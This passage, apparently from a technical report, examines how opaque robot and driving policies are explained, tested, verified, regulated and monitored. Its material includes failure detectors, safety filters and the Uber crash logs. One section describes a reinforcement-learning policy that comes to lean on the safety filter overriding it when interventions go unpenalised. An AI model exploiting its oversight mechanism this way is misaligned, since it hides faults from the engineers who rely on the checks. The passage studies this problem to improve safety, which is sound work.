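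A planner has a particular reason to need soft concepts. If ten hard concepts determine the reward, there are at most 1,024 combinations, and two trajectories with the same combination get the same reward. Two paths along an empty road, one smooth and one slightly jerky, might both score 0 on every hazard, leaving the planner no basis for choosing between them. Small differences in soft scores can settle the choice. Some of these differences may match the label, such as a higher "close to vehicle" score for a smaller gap. Others may carry information about steering or speed that no label covers. Training the planner to match the original's choices makes this extra information more likely to enter the scores, because the original used far more than ten numbers.

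Leakage can also occur between concepts. If cyclists in the training data nearly always ride in marked lanes, a cyclist classifier can score well by detecting the lane markings instead of the cyclist. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* (2025) tests for this by changing parts of the input that should be irrelevant to a concept and checking whether the prediction changes. Many concept-based models failed because their predictors could not always tell one concept from another. An equivalent test for a car would remove the lane markings in simulation and leave the cyclist.

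Evaluations can also overstate how faithful an explanation is. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) examines methods that discover concepts in a trained network without labels, which makes them closer to sparse autoencoders than to CW-Net. Evaluations of these methods often used a complex substitute model to predict the network's output from the concepts. The substitute could score well even if the simple explanation people saw did not clearly lead to that output. Each new method came with its own measure of faithfulness, so nobody could compare the results.

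### Explaining a decision by a similar example

Some factors in a planner's decisions are hard to put into a short label, so prototype-based explanations use examples instead. Kenny and colleagues contrast CW-Net with an earlier prototype-based system, PW-Net (the Prototype-Wrapper Network). People choose a few typical situations, such as a sharp left bend, and the network compares its activations for the current situation with those for each example. The action depends on these similarities. If the current road has a similarity of 0.9 to the left bend and 0.1 to a straight road, and the two examples call for steering angles of 20 and 0 degrees, a weighted average gives 18 degrees. The explanation is that the car steered left because the current road is similar to the left bend.

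A person can understand such an explanation at a glance, but may notice a different similarity from the one the network computed. Two pictures of a left bend, for example, also share the colour of the road, the light and perhaps a row of trees. As with concept scores, the network uses the similarity in its calculation, but what the similarity measures is still unknown.

### What people learned from the display

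A preprint by Kenny and colleagues measured how far 120 people agreed with the safety driver's mistaken beliefs about the car. Agreement averaged 3.37 among those who saw the concept explanations and 5.46 in a control group. This large difference favored the explanations, since agreeing less meant being less mistaken. The researchers also had a fourth situation but dropped it.

The published paper used different studies. According to The Rundown, one was online and involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. A separate study of situational awareness compared the concept display with information about speed and steering, using data from 99 participants who passed attention checks. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events, though The Rundown doesn't give the size of the improvement.

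The recordings for the 99-person study were made on public roads while a person drove the car, so the concept scores didn't control what the car did next. Participants may have predicted better because the display drew their attention to hazards that any driver would respond to, which is useful but isn't the same as understanding the planner.

The preprint's result is limited in a different way, because it covered only situations in which the driver was wrong and the display pointed towards a better explanation. With a precision of 23 per cent, the display must also sometimes be wrong when the driver's first guess is right. People who had learned to rely on it might then give up a correct belief. A study could measure this by mixing both kinds of situation and counting how often people change their minds in each direction.

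### Studies with reinforcement learning agents

Several studies have tested explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning, mostly in games or simple simulations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues, had 124 people watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. With about 31 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from either explanation alone, but its results give no reason to assume that adding a saliency map will help.

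Huber and colleagues got a similar result in 2021 with agents that play Pac-Man. Short videos of important moments helped people understand the agents better than videos of random moments. Adding saliency maps to the videos made no significant difference in most cases. Choosing which moments to show may therefore matter more than marking what the agent responds to in them.

Explanations in words have had better results. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's run and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked any errors in it and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high with the study's own method as with two simpler kinds of explanation or none. For example, if 50 per cent of predictions were correct without the method, an increase of that size would bring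 the figure to between 80 and about 95 per cent. The method's explanations did not differ significantly from ones written by human experts, although that doesn't prove the two were equally good.

This method fits a readable approximation to the agent's recorded behaviour without examining the policy's internals, and a language model then describes the approximation in words. People's better predictions therefore don't show that they understood how the agent decides, and may not carry over to situations unlike those in the recordings.

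In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a map of a simulated search-and-rescue mission with four agents and four tasks, and each used two kinds of explanation to answer questions about what would happen. One kind described each agent separately and could include irrelevant conditions. The other distinguished conditions that were certain to matter from ones that only might, and included what the agents needed from one another. Participants answered more questions correctly with the second kind, but the comparison doesn't show how much either helped compared with simply watching the agents.

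Many studies also measure trust, and it is not obvious whether explanations should raise or lower it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests how well people can identify why an agent failed, and one of its hypotheses is that people who receive explanations will trust the agent more. But a good explanation of a failure might reasonably make them trust it less. In the cyclist test, CW-Net was useful because it made the driver more cautious.

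The clearest evidence that predicting a machine's output and catching its errors are separate skills comes from outside robotics. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) describes several experiments in which a total of 3,800 people predicted apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Most of the studies of reinforcement learning agents measured only how well people could predict what the agent would do.

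A safety driver also has much less time than someone answering questions about apartments. The Rundown reports that, according to the CW-Net project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres if its driver spends two seconds reading the probabilities.

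## Testing and approving a controller that cannot be read

A manufacturer that cannot explain its robot's policy still has to decide whether the robot is safe enough to sell. It can test the robot for thousands of hours, search for conditions that make it fail, or try to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. All three are possible without knowing how the policy works, but each supports a narrower claim than "the robot is safe".

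### What 3,000 hours without a fall can support

Suppose a walking robot completes 3,000 hours of testing without a fall. If falls happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). At one fall per 1,000 hours, a clean record over 3,000 hours has a probability of e^(−3), or just under 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is even less likely. The engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about one fall per 1,000 hours. The general form is

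λ < 3 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to separate trials, so n trials without a failure support a failure probability below about 3/n.

Low fall rates take a very long time to establish. Establishing a limit of one fall per million hours takes three million hours without a fall, which is 342 years for one robot or 125 days for a fleet of 1,000. A single fall during the original 3,000 hours would raise the limit to about 1.6 per 1,000 hours. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99 per cent of the time. To support a rate below one mistake in 10,000 movements, it would have to work for three days without a mistake.

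The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the floor was wet for 1 per cent of the 3,000 hours, the robot spent only 30 hours on wet floors. Having no falls in that time supports only the claim that it falls on wet floors less than once every ten hours. A customer whose floors are wet half the time could see a fall every 20 hours without contradicting the test.

A simulator can supply the hours quickly. With 4,000 copies of a robot running in parallel, as in Rudin and colleagues' training, 3,000 hours take 45 minutes of simulated time. But the result is a limit on how often the robot falls in the simulator, and engineers need real tests to find out how well it carries over to the physical robot.

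More elaborate statistical methods don't remove this problem. Conformal prediction, for example, uses recorded cases to calculate a margin of error for new ones, but it assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this assumption.

### Searching for the pushes that topple a robot

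Random tests are also bad at finding failures that need several things to happen in the right order. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two controllers for the four-legged ANYmal robot, both trained by reinforcement learning. The simpler one was a version of Rudin and colleagues' policy without terrain measurements. With this controller, the robot never fell in 1,000 simulated trials using four standard kinds of push, such as a constant force or a short impact. By the rule of three, this supports a fall probability below 0.3 per cent per trial. The researchers then trained a second network to choose pushes within the same maximum force, rewarding it for making the robot fall, and the robot fell every time.

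The two results don't conflict. The 0.3 per cent applies to random pushes, which almost never have the timing needed to topple this robot.

The other controller was much more robust, and a team had used it in an underground robotics competition. The search could disturb it with forces on the feet, changes to the commanded speed and small errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation. Within limits the researchers considered realistic, no single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. On the real robot, they used only false orientation readings and changing commands. The robot lost its balance on flat ground when the orientation errors could reach 3 degrees, but not when they were limited to 2. In normal operation on a flat indoor floor, its estimates were sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, so errors of this size are ordinary, although the harmful sequence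 may be rare.

Shi and colleagues then fixed the controller without having to work out what was wrong inside the network. They trained it further, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned ones 5 per cent of the time. New searches found no disturbances that toppled it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed commands about as accurately as before.

A search that finds no failures is still weak evidence of safety. After the researchers trained the simpler controller to withstand pushes towards one side, the next search toppled the robot mostly by pushing it towards the other. The result also depends on how engineers set up the search. When the attacking network's reward was the negative of the robot's own reward, the network learned to make the robot walk badly but not fall. Engineers who had run only that version might have concluded that the controller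 was safe. People searching by hand did worse than the learned search. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, only three made the simpler robot fall in the five minutes they each had.

### Moving the objects and changing the instruction

Researchers have built robot-arm benchmarks that systematically change the scene. The results below come from policies, most of them VLAs, that were trained mainly on demonstrations, so they are not findings about reinforcement learning.

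LIBERO is a set of simulated table-top tasks on which recent VLAs usually succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) change conditions in these tasks, such as the position of an object, the angle of the camera or the wording of the instruction. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also disturbs the robot's actions, for example by delaying them. *RoboSeed* (2026) tests a newer model, ABot-M0, on the LIBERO-Plus tasks without further training.

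| Test | Success before the changes | Success after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus*, largest falls reported | 95% | below 30% |
| *LIBERO-MOR*, range across models | 79–97% | 40–63% |
| *RoboSeed*, ABot-M0 on all LIBERO-Plus tasks | 97% | 80% |

The newer model, ABot-M0, does better, but its success rate varies widely with the type of change. It succeeded in about 95 per cent of attempts under different lighting, 66 per cent with a different camera angle and 61 per cent when the robot started in a different pose. Its average would have been higher on a benchmark with a larger share of lighting tests.

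Moving the objects is often particularly damaging. In *LIBERO-PRO*, success rates nearly collapsed after changes to object positions or small changes to the task. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) found that random object poses reduced π0.5's success rate by 12.9 per cent on one-arm tasks and 51.4 per cent on two-arm tasks. This weakness may be avoidable. The policy in *RageVLA* (2026) receives the objects' positions as an input, and its success rate fell far more slowly than π0.5's as the objects moved further away.

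Changes to the instruction are harder to interpret. The models in *LIBERO-Plus* still performed well when the instruction was reworded, but further tests suggested that they tended to ignore it altogether. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a typical failure in which a robot, asked to do a different task in a familiar scene, does the one it was trained on. Testers therefore need to check both that rewording an instruction leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged and that asking for a different task changes it. Some models do depend on the exact words, though. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), rewording lowered π0.5's score by 10.4 percentage points and the scores of two versions of another model by more than 56.

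A manufacturer that chose a model by its standard score could also choose the wrong one. In *LIBERO-MOR*, AVA-VLA scored 95 per cent on the unchanged tasks and CogACT scored 94 per cent, but on the changed tasks AVA-VLA scored 50 per cent and CogACT scored 58 per cent.

### Carrying bounds through a network

Formal verification can cover every input in a range, including those that engineers have not tested. They specify the range, then calculate the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could have, layer by layer, until they have limits on the controller's action.

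Suppose a small network uses the tilt of a rod, between −0.1 and 0.1 radian, to set the strength of a motor's push. One unit returns the tilt if the rod leans right and 0 otherwise. Another returns the size of the tilt if the rod leans left and 0 otherwise. The push is 20 times their sum. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so combining the two ranges gives a push between 0 and 4. But the rod cannot lean both ways at once, so one unit always returns 0 and the true maximum is 2. If the push must never exceed 3, the network is safe, but combining the ranges doesn't prove it.

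Engineers can fix this by splitting the range of tilts into right and left. For tilts to the right, the second unit is always 0 and the push is at most 2. The same limit holds for tilts to the left, which completes the proof. Verification programs automate this splitting with a method called branch and bound, but the number of cases can grow enormously in a large network.

Knowing the limits on a robot's action is not enough to predict where it will go. To do that, engineers have to combine the network with equations for the robot's motion, calculate every state the robot could reach after one step, and repeat. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, a 2025 report on verification tools, gives the example of a network that must keep a car at a safe distance for a certain time.

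The calculated sets can grow even when the robot is converging on a safe state. For example, suppose a cart starts between 0 and 1 centimetre along a track and stops smoothly at 3 centimetres. Its network commands a speed of 60 − 20x centimetres per second at position x, and updates it every 0.02 seconds. The initial speed is between 40 and 60 centimetres per second, so the cart moves between 0.8 and 1.2 centimetres in the first step. Adding these limits to the starting positions gives a range from 0.8 to 2.2 centimetres. The true range is only 1.2 to 1.8, because a cart that starts further back moves faster. After four steps, the calculated range extends to 4.6 centimetres, so the engineers could not rule out a collision with a wall at 4 centimetres, even though the cart never gets past 3.

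Better methods track how position and speed depend on each other. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a method that does this across time steps and splits the network's activations into cases where necessary. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier methods, but states that the best existing programs cannot yet handle the network sizes and complicated motion of practical autonomous systems.

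Accumulating errors also limit how far ahead the calculation can go. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug-delivery controller, explains that such proofs cover only a finite period. A different kind of proof can cover unlimited time. Engineers choose a safe region of states, such as small tilts with low tilt rates, and prove that no single step can take the robot out of it. The robot then stays inside forever, as long as the equations are accurate. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to check these proofs and how to train a controller together with the function that defines its safe region.

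Engineers can still verify only small controllers in a closed loop. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* put the practical limit for one common approach at hundreds of neurons in 2025, and described direct verification of planners with millions as intractable. The number of neurons is only a rough guide to how hard a controller is to verify. Rush and colleagues' walking controller has about 900 units, but it also has memory, and the robot's feet repeatedly hit the ground, which makes the motion much harder to bound than a cart's. A camera adds another difficulty, because nobody can write down the exact set of images that could show a person.

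Engineers can get around the size limit by having a large network plan the path and a small, verified controller follow it. If they can prove that the small controller stays within 10 centimetres of any suitable path, they only need to check that the planned path keeps more than 10 centimetres from every obstacle, and they do not need to understand how the planner produced it.

### What European law requires, and when

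Two articles of the European Union's AI Act come closest to requiring that a controller be understandable. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and the people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to override or stop it.

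Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 of the AI Act now applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery into a group of products exempt from most of the Act's direct duties. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including those two articles.

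| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

Articles 13 and 14 could still apply directly to some robots. For example, a robot that performs emotion recognition could be covered from December 2027, because that is on the list of sensitive uses.

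Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI duties for two years. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The concern is reasonable, but the AI Act's duties for machinery would not have started until August 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that the general health and safety requirements for machines remain fully in force.

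Those general requirements apply whether or not a machine uses AI. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over or move uncontrollably. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode without creating new risks, and it may only back up other safeguards. Meeting both requirements is awkward for a two-legged robot, which falls over if somebody cuts its power. But the regulation allows a stop that keeps the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state.

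According to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, a third party must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as systems of this kind built into a machine. Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, points out that the regulation does not define the phrase. It could cover only systems that continue learning after sale, or also policies that learned earlier and no longer change. Policies with memory are even harder to classify, because the robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube got faster during an attempt although its weights stayed the same.

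The third-party assessment also covers only systems that ensure a safety function. That clearly includes a network that detects people and stops the robot, but it may not include one that makes the robot walk, even though a fall could injure someone. The AI Act defines a safety component more broadly. The Omnibus narrowed that definition by excluding AI used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience, but the definition still covers parts whose failure endangers people, which might include the walking network. But a product's AI counts as high-risk only if the law also requires a third-party assessment, so the walking network could still not count as high-risk.

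Standards such as ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots and the installations around them, provide the technical detail. Its 2025 revision made the requirements for safety functions more explicit, added cybersecurity and incorporated earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. The standard relies on functions such as speed limits and protective stops, which engineers can test separately from the policy that chooses the movements. Because it is written for industry, it offers less help with home robots.

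The European Union has not yet approved any standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime and to take account of the state of science and technology.

### Whether anyone has to understand the policy

None of these rules clearly requires a manufacturer to know what its network computes. Article 14 requires the person overseeing a robot to understand what it can and cannot do, and test results could show this. Article 13 is harder to apply because it is unclear what it would mean to interpret a stream of joint targets. Displaying the robot's planned path might be enough to comply.

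The Machinery Regulation comes closer in its section on ergonomics, which requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to tell their operators in a comprehensible way what they are going to do and why. "Stopping because a person is near" would probably satisfy this, but the message could be wrong about the cause, as the safety driver's explanations were in the CW-Net tests. The regulation does not require evidence that the stated reason determined the action. The requirements due by August 2028 could be stricter, but they are supposed to reflect the AI Act, which does not require such evidence either.

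### Whether behaviour is enough evidence

Supporters of accepting behavioural evidence often draw a comparison with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers explained in 1971 how it worked. Supporters argue that if trials can establish that a drug is safe enough without a known mechanism, trials should be able to do the same for a robot. Understanding a mechanism doesn't guarantee safety, as the pendulum formula on an icy track shows. Requiring a readable policy could also exclude the robot that falls least, although Cynthia Rudin would question whether a readable policy has to perform worse.

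The comparison with drug trials is weaker than it looks. A drug stays the same molecule after its trial, but a manufacturer can retrain a policy overnight, and the 3,000 hours of testing then apply only to the old weights. A robot's conditions can also change more abruptly than a drug's. Patients differ, but their bodies have much in common, and trials can include many of them. The VLAs that succeeded on over 90 per cent of standard tasks often failed when somebody moved an object on the same table. Drug trials have a similar weakness when they leave out groups who later take the drug, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

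However, researchers discovered the failures in these benchmarks, and those of the ANYmal controllers, by observing behaviour. The earlier tests were too narrow to reveal the failures, and broader tests exposed them without anyone reading the network. This is a good argument for requiring directed searches for failures and tests under changed conditions before approval, not just hours of normal operation.

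Broader tests still include only changes that somebody thought of or a search could produce. Partial knowledge of the network could suggest others, such as moving the lit sign in the charging-dock example. For an arm in a fenced cell, with known parts and a verified speed limit, behavioural evidence is probably sufficient, because the manufacturer can keep the conditions close to those it tested. A robot in a care home will meet wet floors, rearranged furniture and unpredictable people, and no manufacturer can promise its tests covered them all.

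## Detecting failure and overriding the policy during operation

Because tests before sale cannot cover every situation, engineers also monitor the robot while it works. Even without understanding the policy, they can build a failure detector that raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong, and a safety filter that changes a dangerous command before it reaches the motors.

### Too fast for a person to check

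A policy that issues a command every 20 milliseconds issues 50 a second and 1.44 million in an eight-hour shift, so a person can't approve each movement. A person can watch the robot run, but if they take a second to notice a problem and press a button, the policy will have issued about 50 more commands.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stand still, but a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride may fall onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A safer response might be to finish the step and then crouch, which is only possible while the robot still has its balance. Similarly, the pendulum's cart can't recover a rod that leans by more than about 17 degrees, so an alarm set at 20 degrees would correctly detect the failure but too late to prevent it.

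### From a recording to an alarm

A failure detector computes a score from sensor readings, the policy's commands or the activations inside the network, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *SAFE* (2025) compares several of these signals on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learned mainly from demonstrations. It evaluates them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

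The policy's uncertainty about its own actions was a poor signal of failure. Scores based on the probabilities the policy assigned to its chosen actions averaged between 0.48 and 0.56 on familiar tasks. A policy can assign high probability to the wrong action, as when OpenVLA missed an object and carried on with the placing movement. Drawing several possible actions and measuring how much they differ worked better, but drawing ten instead of one slowed one model by a factor of 1.5 and another by 2.2.

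The detector in *SAFE* uses activations from the policy's last layer and adds less than a millisecond. In one version, a small network g turns the activations eₜ at each step into a number, a function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Ten ordinary steps at 0.1 followed by five bad ones at 0.8 add up to a score of 5. The score rises during every run, so the threshold has to change with time. *SAFE* sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using the scores of successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs (say 5 per cent) cross it. This limit holds only if the new runs resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for a new task. It doesn't restrict how many failures the detector misses, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit.

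In simulation, this version averaged 0.78 on tasks left out of the detector's training and 0.81 on familiar tasks. The best alternative averaged 0.74 on the new tasks.

Some detectors need no examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that looks for erratic changes between successive plans and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates progress with a linear probe on π0.5's activations, trained only on successful runs. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does use failed runs, and predicts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, engineers could keep the value function and treat a sudden drop in its forecast as a warning. However, the forecast can be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where they need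 it.

### Two tests of how much warning activations give

Two studies from 2026 used sparse autoencoders to test whether a failure detector could also be readable. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) gave features names such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it was correct at least 90 per cent of the times the feature was active, including on runs not used to choose the name.

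Ahmed and colleagues' detector records whether each named feature is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has been switching on and off. The score is usually a weighted sum of these numbers, and the detector raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. They set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of successful training runs would cause a false alarm. As a baseline, they built the same kind of detector on the full activations.

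| Policy and test | AUROC, full activations | AUROC, named features | False alarms, full activations | False alarms, named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% | 5% |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6% | 3% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4% | 4% |
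| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3% | 2% |
| π0.5, real robot at a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5, real robot stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% | 0% |

In these tests, detectors using the readable, named features were about as accurate as those using the full activations. The OpenVLA tests included one unseen task in each group, but the scores combine it with familiar tasks in new starting positions, so they don't show how well the detector handles new tasks. LingBot-VLA's scores are low partly because the detectors received only the opening frames, and most of the failures with the pot happened later.

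Most alarms came after the run had started to go wrong. In the simulated π0.5 tests, the detector caught 99 per cent of failures, a median of 10 steps after the failure began. A version using the full activations caught 95 per cent, with a median delay of 25 steps. A simple rule that raised an alarm when a run lasted longer than 95 per cent of successful ones took 158 steps. On the real robot, the main detector's results were consistent with guessing. The best of several other versions caught 8 of 11 stove failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs.

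A language model then used the named features to describe what had gone wrong. It identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be checked, so the explanations are much less reliable than the alarm.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, asked whether a failure alarm comes early enough for the robot to recover. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated tasks and kept 95 runs for testing. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6 per cent of the 500 runs. At each step, a logistic regression predicted the run's outcome from either sparse features or raw activations, averaged over the last 40 steps. Its AUROC was 0.81 with the sparse features and 0.80 with the raw activations. Both versions were more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, except late on, when nearly all the remaining runs were failures.

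To find the point of no return, the researchers restored saved moments from the failed runs and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the first tested moment from which every continuation failed, and after which none succeeded. An alarm before this point leaves time to act:

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failures flagged in time | Median warning |
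|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At 20 steps a second, 70 steps take 3.5 seconds. The estimates are rough, because all four continuations from a state can easily fail even when the policy has a small chance of recovering. They also measure only whether this policy could recover, not whether a person or a better controller could.

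Before the point of no return, the detector's AUROC was 0.71 with sparse features and 0.65 with raw activations, with wide, overlapping margins of error. Much of this performance may come from recognising which tasks are difficult. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12 per cent at putting two moka pots on a stove to 80 per cent at putting a book in a caddy. Scoring each of the 500 runs only by its task's overall failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70. The study doesn't show how much of the detector's performance depends on the robot's behaviour during a run, because its baseline ignores the task and it didn't test the detector on new tasks.

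### Why most alarms can be false

About half the runs in that study failed, but a robot in commercial use should fail much less often. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, a detector that catches 90 per cent of failures will flag 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 successful runs, it adds 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, are real. If each run takes a minute, the operator gets a false alarm about every 20 minutes and may start to ignore the alarms.

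In an unfamiliar building where 30 per cent of runs fail, the same detector would raise 270 real alarms and 35 false ones per 1,000 runs, so 89 per cent of its alarms would be real. A manufacturer therefore can't say how far to trust an alarm without knowing how often the robot fails. At the strictest threshold in Rogers and colleagues' table, a 2 per cent failure rate would produce about 7 timely warnings and 137 false alarms per 1,000 runs.

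Requiring two such detectors to agree would leave about 16 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones, but only if their errors were independent. Two detectors that use the same camera will probably make many of the same mistakes. Engineers can also match the response to the reliability of the alarm. Slowing down for a second after a false alarm does little harm, so a robot can do that often and call a person only if the score stays high.

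### Changing a command before it reaches the motors

A safety filter doesn't wait for a person. It uses a model of the robot to predict the effect of each command, and changes the command if the robot would leave a safe set, meaning the states from which it can still avoid harm. Engineers often define this set with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command only if

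dh/dt ≥ −kh

where k is a positive constant. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it must fall more slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all.

Take a robot driving towards a wall at speed v, with distance d left and a maximum braking rate of b. It needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/2b, the distance left over after braking. Substituting this into the condition limits the acceleration a that the policy can command:

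a ≤ b(kh/v − 1)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. At that speed and with k equal to 1, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 2 when the robot is five metres from the wall, where h is 4. At three metres, it allows no acceleration. At 1.5 metres, h is 0.5 and the robot has to brake at 1.5 or harder, so if the policy commands an acceleration of 1, the filter replaces it with −1.5. At one metre, the filter allows only full braking.

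The guarantee depends on the value of b. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs two metres to stop. At 1.5 metres from the wall, it would be inside the supposedly safe set but would still hit the wall at 1 metre per second under full braking. A sensor that overestimates distance by 0.3 metres would let the robot plan to stop up to 0.3 metres beyond the wall's surface. Engineers can allow for both errors by assuming the weaker brakes and subtracting 0.3 metres from every reading. The robot must then be braking fully by 2.3 metres from the wall instead of one, so it will be slower on dry floors too. No safety margin helps if the sensor fails to detect an obstacle, such as a glass door.

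The safe set is much harder to write down for a walking robot, because balance depends on the whole body and on where the feet can land next. Engineers may instead provide a backup controller that takes over entirely, for example to crouch or step sideways. The switch must happen in a state from which the backup works. If engineers train the backup by reinforcement learning, they have a second opaque policy to test.

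### How a backup can hide a faulty policy

In the CW-Net tests, a rule-based system braked for a cyclist whom the planner would have hit, and the driver credited the planner for stopping. Engineers can make the same mistake when they read accident statistics.

Suppose a policy issues a dangerous command in 1 of every 100 runs and the backup prevents 99 per cent of the resulting accidents. In 3,000 runs, engineers should expect about 30 interventions and 0.3 accidents. Suppose retraining then raises the rate of dangerous commands to 1 in every 20 runs. Another 3,000 runs should produce about 150 interventions but only 1.5 accidents, with about a one-in-five chance of no accidents. Engineers who count only accidents could easily miss that the policy has become five times worse, but the number of interventions would make it obvious. They should also record what the policy commanded before the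 backup changed it.

The backup controller may be less likely to succeed in the same conditions that make the policy fail. For example, a wet floor can both make the policy misjudge the robot's speed and lengthen the braking distance that the backup relies on.

Reinforcement learning can make a policy more dependent on the safety filter that overrides it. If the filter runs during training and its interventions carry no penalty, a policy that brakes for obstacles may earn the same return as one that relies on the filter to brake. In that case, training does not favor learning to brake. Penalizing each intervention would correct this, and testing the policy in simulation with the filter off would show whether it had learned to brake.

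### Reconstructing a crash from its logs

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report in 2019. The car's software had separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path, and its logs allowed investigators to follow the decision almost step by step:

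| Seconds before impact | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software identified an imminent collision but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car began to slow down and sounded an alert |
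| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to work out that she was crossing the road. The developers had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless hard braking. They had also disabled the car manufacturer's own emergency braking while their software was driving. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking away from the road until about a second before the impact. Investigators could therefore identify faults in the software, the backup and the supervision.

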